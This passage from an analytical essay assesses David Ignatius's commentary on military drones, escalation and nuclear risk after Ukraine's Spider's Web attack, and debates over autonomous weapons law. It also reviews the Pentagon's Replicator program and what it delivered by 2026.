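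According to the same report, these weapons are at least five years from service. Running the software on a drone drains its battery. Developers also have too little real data about how Chinese forces would behave in a large war, so they would have to train the software partly on synthetic data. The Hornet strikes suggest that simple autonomy arrived sooner, but hitting vehicles on a known supply route is much easier than telling a landing ship from a freighter in a crowded strait.

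The weapons Ignatius favors may be least usable in a blockade, which the Belfer Center thinks is China's most likely strategy. The center expects American leaders to hold back fully autonomous weapons then and confine autonomy to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying advanced mines. Both governments would be trying to apply pressure without starting a war, and if a drone misidentified a coast guard ship and sank it, Beijing would have no way to tell whether the cause was a software error or an order.

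### The dangers he names

Ignatius raises serious dangers in a sentence or two and moves on. In the 2024 column he wrote that the danger of escalation and proliferation "is huge", quoted a campaign for new law, and returned to drone production. In *A “Good” War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening, But Dangers Lurk*, the second part of the 2022 series, he also asked what would happen if an entrepreneur waged a private war, if authoritarian movements took over democracies and their technology, or if algorithms began making decisions "at speeds that humans can't match".

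The drones that Ukraine used against Russian air bases in 2025 show how easily the technology can spread. They ran on free autopilot software and hobbyist computers, which almost any armed group can get. Ignatius's view of proliferation has changed depending on who is selling. In April 2026 he reported approvingly that Ukraine was offering its expertise to European governments.

Ignatius's example of the danger from private owners was Musk, who had briefly threatened to cut off Ukraine's satellite service in 2022 and could do so if he wanted more money or thought Ukraine should compromise. Russia's loss of Starlink in 2026 is further evidence of how much depends on one company's network, though that loss helped Ukraine, which Ignatius supports.

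Ignatius pointed out that software for spotting Russian soldiers is not very different from the facial recognition that helps China repress its citizens. Autonomous weapons would pose a further danger, because a drone, unlike a soldier, cannot refuse to fire on a crowd. But his evidence is about surveillance, and he gives no case of a government using autonomous weapons against its citizens.

Ignatius never reconciled his 2022 worry about decisions made faster than human thought with his January 2026 reporting, which treated that speed as the selling point of Ukraine's air defense. Autonomy is probably easiest to justify in an interceptor aimed at a Shahed drone, because the target has nobody aboard. The main risks are hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft, or dropping wreckage on a town.

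Even here, humans can end up with little control. Aloian imagined "only like 10 guys" approving interceptions for the whole country. If 1,000 Shaheds arrived evenly over a day, each of the ten would have about 14 minutes per decision. If 500 came in one hour, each would have 72 seconds, and would probably approve whatever the software proposed. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that the same pressures will remove people from targeting altogether.

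Ignatius explains escalation the least. In its report, the Belfer Center describes one way it could happen before any fighting starts. China could see an American drone buildup as provocative and respond with more drones and defenses, which would alarm Washington. The tension could set off the war that both buildups were supposed to prevent. The Belfer Center and Klare both think such a race could favor China.

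### Spider's Web

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine carried out an attack that risked escalation more directly. Its security service had hidden small drones in wooden cabins on cargo trucks and hired unwitting Russian drivers to park the trucks near four air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones flew out. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* prices the drones at $600 to $1,000 each, or at most $117,000 in total, not counting 18 months of preparation. Ukraine assessed that the drones damaged 41 aircraft and destroyed at least ten bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons.

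Pilots outside Russia controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, while an autopilot kept them steady when the signal lagged. CSIS thinks software may have helped aim them at weak points such as fuel tanks, but there is no public confirmation. The operation is therefore weak evidence about autonomy, although it is good evidence of what cheap drones can reach.

Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons. One reassuring interpretation is that nuclear powers will tolerate substantial attacks by cheap drones, and that the threshold for nuclear war is higher than their doctrines suggest. But Russia had reasons for restraint, since the bombers were only one part of its nuclear forces and it was using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

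*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, takes the darker view that the threat of nuclear retaliation failed to protect the nuclear forces themselves, and foresees a crisis of stability. Every nuclear power now has to consider that an enemy could destroy some of its bombers with drones launched from a parked truck. A country might respond by building shelters, which would do no harm, but it might also keep its forces on higher alert or let lower-level commanders launch them, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

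The more pessimistic reading seems better supported, because a single attack that did not lead to escalation is weak evidence about the risk. If an operation like this had a 5 percent chance of provoking a nuclear response, nineteen out of twenty would still end without one, as this one did.

Ignatius (2025), in *Ukraine's dirty war is just getting started*, published that week, expected escalation through more assassinations, sabotage and attacks on countries that supply either side, and did not mention nuclear weapons. He also worried about Ukraine's neighbors, and by April 2026 he wrote that Russian drones were already buzzing Europe. His 2025 column also describes several cases of restraint. Ukrainian officials considered attacking Russian troops in Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova, and a Russian naval ship in Cape Town, but decided against both. They had time to change their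 minds, which they would not have with a weapon acting at machine speed.

### Are swarms "addictive"?

Ignatius was known as a critic of drones before he began arguing for them. When President Barack Obama sent armed Predators to Libya in April 2011, Ignatius called it a mistake because many Muslims saw the aircraft as "a symbol of the arrogance of U.S. power" (quoted in Time's *Post Pundit*). That September, in a column that Small Wars Journal's *Addicted to Drones* (2011) lists as "The Price of Becoming Addicted to Drones", Ignatius (2011) warned that weapons that project power without risking troops "can become addictive". He granted that drones might reduce civilian deaths, but wanted the United States to use them sparingly. In a March 2013 column reposted by the Belfer Center, he called them a weapon of last resort.

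The law professor Kenneth Anderson replied in *Three Quick Comments on David Ignatius’ Critique of Drones*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. If drones spare civilians, he argued, giving them up means either using less precise weapons, which would kill more people, or not attacking. The choice not to attack is a judgment about the war, and it can't be settled by objecting to one weapon. In an earlier post there, he had objected that anyone who thinks drones make force too easy to use must want soldiers and civilians to face more danger so that leaders will hesitate.

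Anderson was right that Ignatius had not spelled out an alternative, but "sparingly" implies one, which is to attack less often. Anderson restated his case in *Tactically Precise, Strategically Incontinent?* on Opinio Juris, where one reader objected that a government need not base its policy on the weapons it happens to have. A weapon that spares leaders the political damage of an attack can also change which wars they choose, so the weapon and the war are harder to separate than Anderson allowed.

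Swarms would spare a country's own troops even more thoroughly than Predators do, so the temptation to use force casually would remain. Anderson's defense applies less well to swarms, because it rests on precision, which he attributed to long surveillance and years of intelligence work on the ground. A cheap drone hunting under jamming has no analyst watching its target for hours. But the warning fits small wars against weak opponents better than a defense of Taiwan. The United States used Predators against groups that could hardly strike back, while China could, and fear of retaliation strongly discourages casual use.

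It fits Ukraine worst, because Ukraine did not choose its war. In 2024 Ignatius quoted Tskhakaia's motto, "The drones are fighting, not the people". He did not mention that this was what had worried him in 2011.

### Saving soldiers, and making law

Tskhakaia argues for autonomy on the grounds that lives are Ukraine's scarcest resource. But in 2024 remote control already let the country's roughly 20,000 drone operators work away from the front line, often in bunkers. Autonomy lets each operator manage more drones, and fewer drones fail on the way and need replacing by another crew. Both help an army short of people, though less than Tskhakaia's argument suggests.

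The campaigners whom Ignatius quoted want law that would "create boundaries between what is acceptable and unacceptable". Their best argument concerns responsibility for unlawful killings. A weapon that has lost contact has to apply the laws of war without human help, as the Belfer Center acknowledges, and its software is too complex for people to follow how it reaches decisions. The center's report therefore calls for accuracy and for records that investigators can trace. These may help to find the cause of an unlawful killing, but they don't settle who should be held responsible.

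A treaty might preserve the uses that save the most lives by allowing machines to intercept other machines but forbidding them to select people as targets. Enforcing it would be hard, because a software update could make a compliant drone break the rule.

Governments are not close to such a treaty. United Nations talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate one. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American opposition also weakened the outcome and that the agreement leaves open whether any future rules would be binding.

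Two days earlier, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of artificial intelligence, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention weapons. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

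Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which seems to rule out a drone that chooses its own target. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer who ordered a thousand drones into the Taiwan Strait would meet this second standard even if each drone then picked its own ship to attack.

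## Speed: what Replicator promised and delivered

In the spring of 2024, the Pentagon was just starting to receive drones from Replicator. On June 4, Ignatius published "The Pentagon is learning how to change at the speed of war", which the U.S.-Ukraine Foundation's *Pentagon advances into 21st Century because of war in Ukraine* (2024) reprints in full.

### The column of June 2024

Ignatius began with Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain who had campaigned for cheap weapons since at least 2009. In his polemic "Buy Fords, Not Ferraris", Hendrix argued that carriers had become too expensive to operate and too vulnerable to risk against a serious enemy. He also wanted the Navy to test autonomous vessels on Lake Michigan, out of China's sight, at a site he called "Area 52". Ignatius wrote that nobody seemed to listen because the old weapons were an "addiction" that benefited many congressional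 districts. He had made the same charge against drones in 2011.

By 2024 Ignatius saw "a flicker of good news". Hendrix and Brose told him that resistance to change might finally be weakening, and this time he mentioned that Brose worked for Anduril. He wrote that the war in Ukraine was driving the change and that Hicks was leading it. He called Replicator's timetable "unimaginably fast for the Pentagon" and repeated Hicks's claim that in five months the program had done what normally takes two to three years. The first drones had reached troops in May.

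Ignatius also cited the Air Force's plan to have at least 1,000 uncrewed jets flying alongside its crewed ones by the end of the decade. Kendall expected each jet to cost $25 million to $30 million, which would make the fleet at least 25 times as expensive as Replicator. The Navy was using uncrewed vessels in the Persian Gulf, the Mediterranean and the Caribbean, and had formed a squadron nicknamed the "Hell Hounds", which it hoped would grow to hundreds of small robot boats. Four larger vessels had just spent five months crossing the Pacific. Dave Lewis, a retired vice admiral whose company supported that voyage, told Ignatius that the Navy would need a "robotic systems command" as powerful as the organization that built its nuclear fleet. Ignatius concluded that the revolution was "long overdue".

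A military can be fast at deciding what to buy, getting it made in large numbers, and preparing units to fight with it. Ukraine has had to do all three at once. Ignatius's evidence was mostly about deciding what to buy. Hicks's five months ended before any drone had arrived. On production, Ignatius had one delivery of unstated size and several plans. The Pacific voyage shows sailors learning to use new machines, but it involved only four machines.

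Hicks and Sherman later cited the column as a sign that the press had warmed to Replicator. But the column adds little evidence that the program was working, because Ignatius relied largely on Hicks for his information about it.

### How Replicator chose and paid for its drones

Hicks ran the program through a quarterly committee that she chaired with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, coordinated the work between meetings. Military commands described what they needed, the armed services nominated drones that could do the job, and DIU and others worked out how many the manufacturers could build and at what price.

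Normally each office waits for a memo from the one before it, and Hicks and Sherman write that these steps can take one to two years. Replicator's staff worked on the steps at the same time and brought everyone whose agreement was needed onto one secure call. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her speech. This largely supports her public claims about speed, although "one to two years" is shorter than the "two to three" that Ignatius repeated. Her earlier figure may have included more steps.

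The best-known choice was AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also lists two Anduril aircraft, the Altius-600 and the Ghost-X, and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works, along with uncrewed boats and software from seven companies. Brose therefore worked for one of the program's suppliers. In December 2023, when other executives complained anonymously to Politico that Replicator was disorganized, he told them on LinkedIn to "lend a hand" and bluntly told them to be quiet.

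The program was to cost about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon planned to find the first half in existing budgets, and asked Congress for permission to move $300 million from programs that were slow to spend their money. Congress passed the 2024 budget months late, in March, canceling the slow-moving funds and putting "more than $200,000,000" into Replicator. Hicks and Sherman say this figure was deliberately lower than the real total, to avoid revealing what the Pentagon was buying. The Pentagon requested $500 million for the second year, but Congress never passed a regular defense budget for that year. A separate law supplied what appears to be the same sum in July 2025, eight weeks before the deadline.

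Prototypes often fail to reach production, a problem known as the valley of death, because money for research can't pay for production and a new request takes about two years to go through the budget process. To get around this, Replicator could draw on some DIU funds that were usable for research, production or maintenance, and it favored drones that were already well along in development. Aditi Kumar, then DIU's deputy director, recalled in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that the maker of the Switchblade 600 was still producing it "in the single digits" when Replicator took it up. Her team also backed some unproven designs to give new companies a chance.

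In 2024 Hicks approved a second group of systems and began requiring whoever nominated a system to find the money for it, unless it was software. She reasoned that a service would be more likely to take ownership of a drone it had paid for.

### Thousands promised, hundreds counted

Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances. He underestimated how fast the Pentagon could choose weapons, but he was largely right about deliveries.

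Hicks had promised "multiple thousands" of systems. By January 2025 the plan was for 2,500 to 3,000, more than half of them Switchblade 600s, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. A billion dollars divided among 3,000 systems is about $333,000 each, though some of the money went to software and testing. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* puts the Switchblade at well over $100,000 and compares it with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300. AeroVironment says the Switchblade can destroy large air-defense systems, so the two are not equivalent, but a commander would think much harder about losing a Switchblade than a $300 drone.

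T.S. Allen, the Army officer who directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU, is the only named insider to have given a count. At Brookings in August 2025, he said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" by the time he left, about two months earlier. Thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". Allen counted that as a win, but Hicks had promised to field the drones, not just order them.

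Other reports of "hundreds" add less evidence than they seem to. The Congressional Research Service says only hundreds had arrived by the summer of 2025, but its source is the Brookings event, and Responsible Statecraft relies on the Service's report. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) attributes the figure to several current and former officials but names only Allen. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

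Replicator almost certainly missed its goal. Allen's count stops around June, so the total could have risen before the deadline at the end of August. But the program had delivered fewer than a thousand drones in the 13 months after the first delivery, and to reach even 2,000 it would have had to deliver more than a thousand in the last two or three months.

The new administration spoke as if the program were succeeding but did not say how many systems it had delivered. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, which could be true even if it had delivered only five hundred. In August, an official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was ensuring a "successful transition" of Replicator's systems to the forces that would use them, but declined to say more.

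Hicks and Sherman wrote in June 2026 that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry met the deadline, or why it might have failed to. Hicks considered the program on track when they left office in January 2025, and since then they have known only what is public. They think the program may have reached its goal later. They mention one possible cause of delay, the high winds and wildfires in Southern California that interrupted AeroVironment's production in early 2025. AeroVironment was due to supply more than half of the drones, so trouble there alone could have kept Replicator from meeting its target.

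The Wall Street Journal reported other causes in September 2025. Some systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in the planned numbers, and three of about a dozen were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Army also turned down newer Switchblades to avoid delays, although AeroVironment said they worked much better under jamming. In that case, the rush to deliver on time may have left soldiers with worse drones.

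### Drones without a doctrine

Meeting the deadline would not have shown that American forces knew how to use the drones. In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) argue that the Pentagon bought hardware through Replicator without working out how groups of autonomous weapons would fight. They wanted a doctrine, meaning official guidance on how to organize, command and fight with a force. David Petraeus is a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan.

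Their reason is that a commander has to give software much more explicit instructions than a trusted subordinate would need. The orders must set the area, time limit, permitted targets and conditions for calling off the attack, all before the enemy cuts the link. A commander might, for example, let drones attack armored vehicles in a certain corridor but require a person's approval within 500 meters of a hospital. Petraeus and Flanagan wrote that, as of March 2026, the United States had no joint doctrine for such forces and no major command had the job of writing one. Revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months.

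Replicator was not as narrowly focused on hardware as critics have charged. Kumar said that military commands wrote plans for using the drones, and that DIU spent much of its money on software. She admitted that after Hicks's speech "we all went to hardware", but said her team then realized that thousands of drones would be of little help to a commander without a good way to direct them. Allen's staff spent about six months just gathering the Pentagon's scattered data so that developers could use it.

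But much work remained. Kumar said that coordinating more than about 30 drones is technically much harder than coordinating a smaller group. In January 2025 the military was still deciding where to station Replicator's drones, most of which would struggle to reach a fight in the Pacific. Paparo thought they should probably be put on ships.

Allen described an Army brigade whose commander had no modern drones when he took over. Replicator gave him Switchblades and two kinds of reconnaissance drone, and in exercises they proved to be among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour telling Allen's office what still needed fixing. The story is good evidence that some units were learning, although it comes from the man who supplied the drones. Allen thought ground forces needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

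Allen also saw a problem that better software won't solve, because almost nobody in the American forces, he said, sees their main job as denying an enemy the use of air, land or sea. They expect to win control of those areas. Ukraine has shown that drones are good at denial, and Ignatius's case for cheap weapons depends on it, but officers who don't plan to fight that way will tend to treat drones as a useful extra.

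The robot boats that Ignatius praised in 2024 show how much opinions of Replicator differ. The Wall Street Journal's sources called buying hundreds of them a mistake. They said the boats were not suited to long, complex missions in the Pacific and the Navy officers who pushed for them did not understand their limits. Allen thought that Replicator's work with the Navy would be its most important achievement, and that by the late 2020s the United States would probably have the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels. Both could be right, since a large fleet of short-range boats would still be poorly suited to a war over Taiwan.

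Replicator's defenders reply that its larger purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. Hicks had announced this aim alongside the numerical goal, so it was not invented later to excuse the missed deadline. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped plan the program, told Air Force Times that it showed "this is a solvable problem". Kumar cited a procedure for helping small suppliers protect themselves from hackers, which later programs can reuse. These are real gains in how the Pentagon makes decisions and buys weapons, but they don't answer Petraeus and Flanagan, whose main complaint is about how units will fight.

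The Pentagon has since acted on part of that complaint. Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robot warfare command under a four-star general. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. In Ignatius's column more than two years earlier, Lewis had asked for something similar for the Navy.

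That same month, the Army was preparing to end one airborne infantry battalion's special drone mission, which drew on lessons from Ukraine. Four members of Congress objected, as Harper (2026) describes in *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership*.

### What can be traced to Replicator

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command, took over Replicator's first phase in 2025 and is its most direct successor. A new task force took over the second phase, which the Pentagon had started in September 2024 to stop enemy drones. Paparo said Replicator was "alive" when asked about it in December 2025.

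The connection to the Pentagon's "drone dominance" policy is looser. Hegseth issued a memo in July 2025 called "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance", and in November Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army would try to buy at least a million drones in two to three years. Hicks and Sherman are confident that Replicator helped lay the foundation for any success these efforts have, but they don't identify a contract or a factory that depended on it. Kumar said Replicator's orders were too small to really test American supply chains, so the program probably did little to prepare industry for a million drones. The war in Ukraine alone could explain the new policy.

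LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is harder to judge. It is an American drone modeled on the Shahed. The military fielded it in about 18 months, the speed Hicks had promised, and first used it in combat in 2026, during the Iran war. At Brookings, Kumar mentioned a low-cost copy of the Shahed "which we started to work on" and which the new administration had recently declassified. Its developers aimed for a price of $10,000 to $50,000, while comparable American drones cost $150,000 to $200,000.

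She apparently meant LUCAS, but she did not name it or call it part of Replicator, and "we" could mean the whole Pentagon. Hicks and Sherman cite an article about the drone's use in Iran to support their suggestion that Replicator may come to be seen as a turning point, but they do not claim that Replicator produced LUCAS. People who worked on Replicator may well have helped to start LUCAS, but there is no public evidence that Replicator chose it or paid for it.

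Defense One reported that Shield AI would add its Hivemind piloting software to LUCAS, and called this emphasis on software a break with Replicator. This overstates the difference, because software was also central to Replicator's second group of systems. DAWG is pursuing much the same idea as Replicator, with far larger ambitions. The administration's fiscal 2027 plan included more than $70 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The request for DAWG was $54.6 billion, more than a hundred times Replicator's yearly budget.

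Congress has not provided that money. The request depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, and Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported in August that none of the congressional spending bills accounted for it. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation in mid-October. The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its regular defense bill, about twice Replicator's annual funding.
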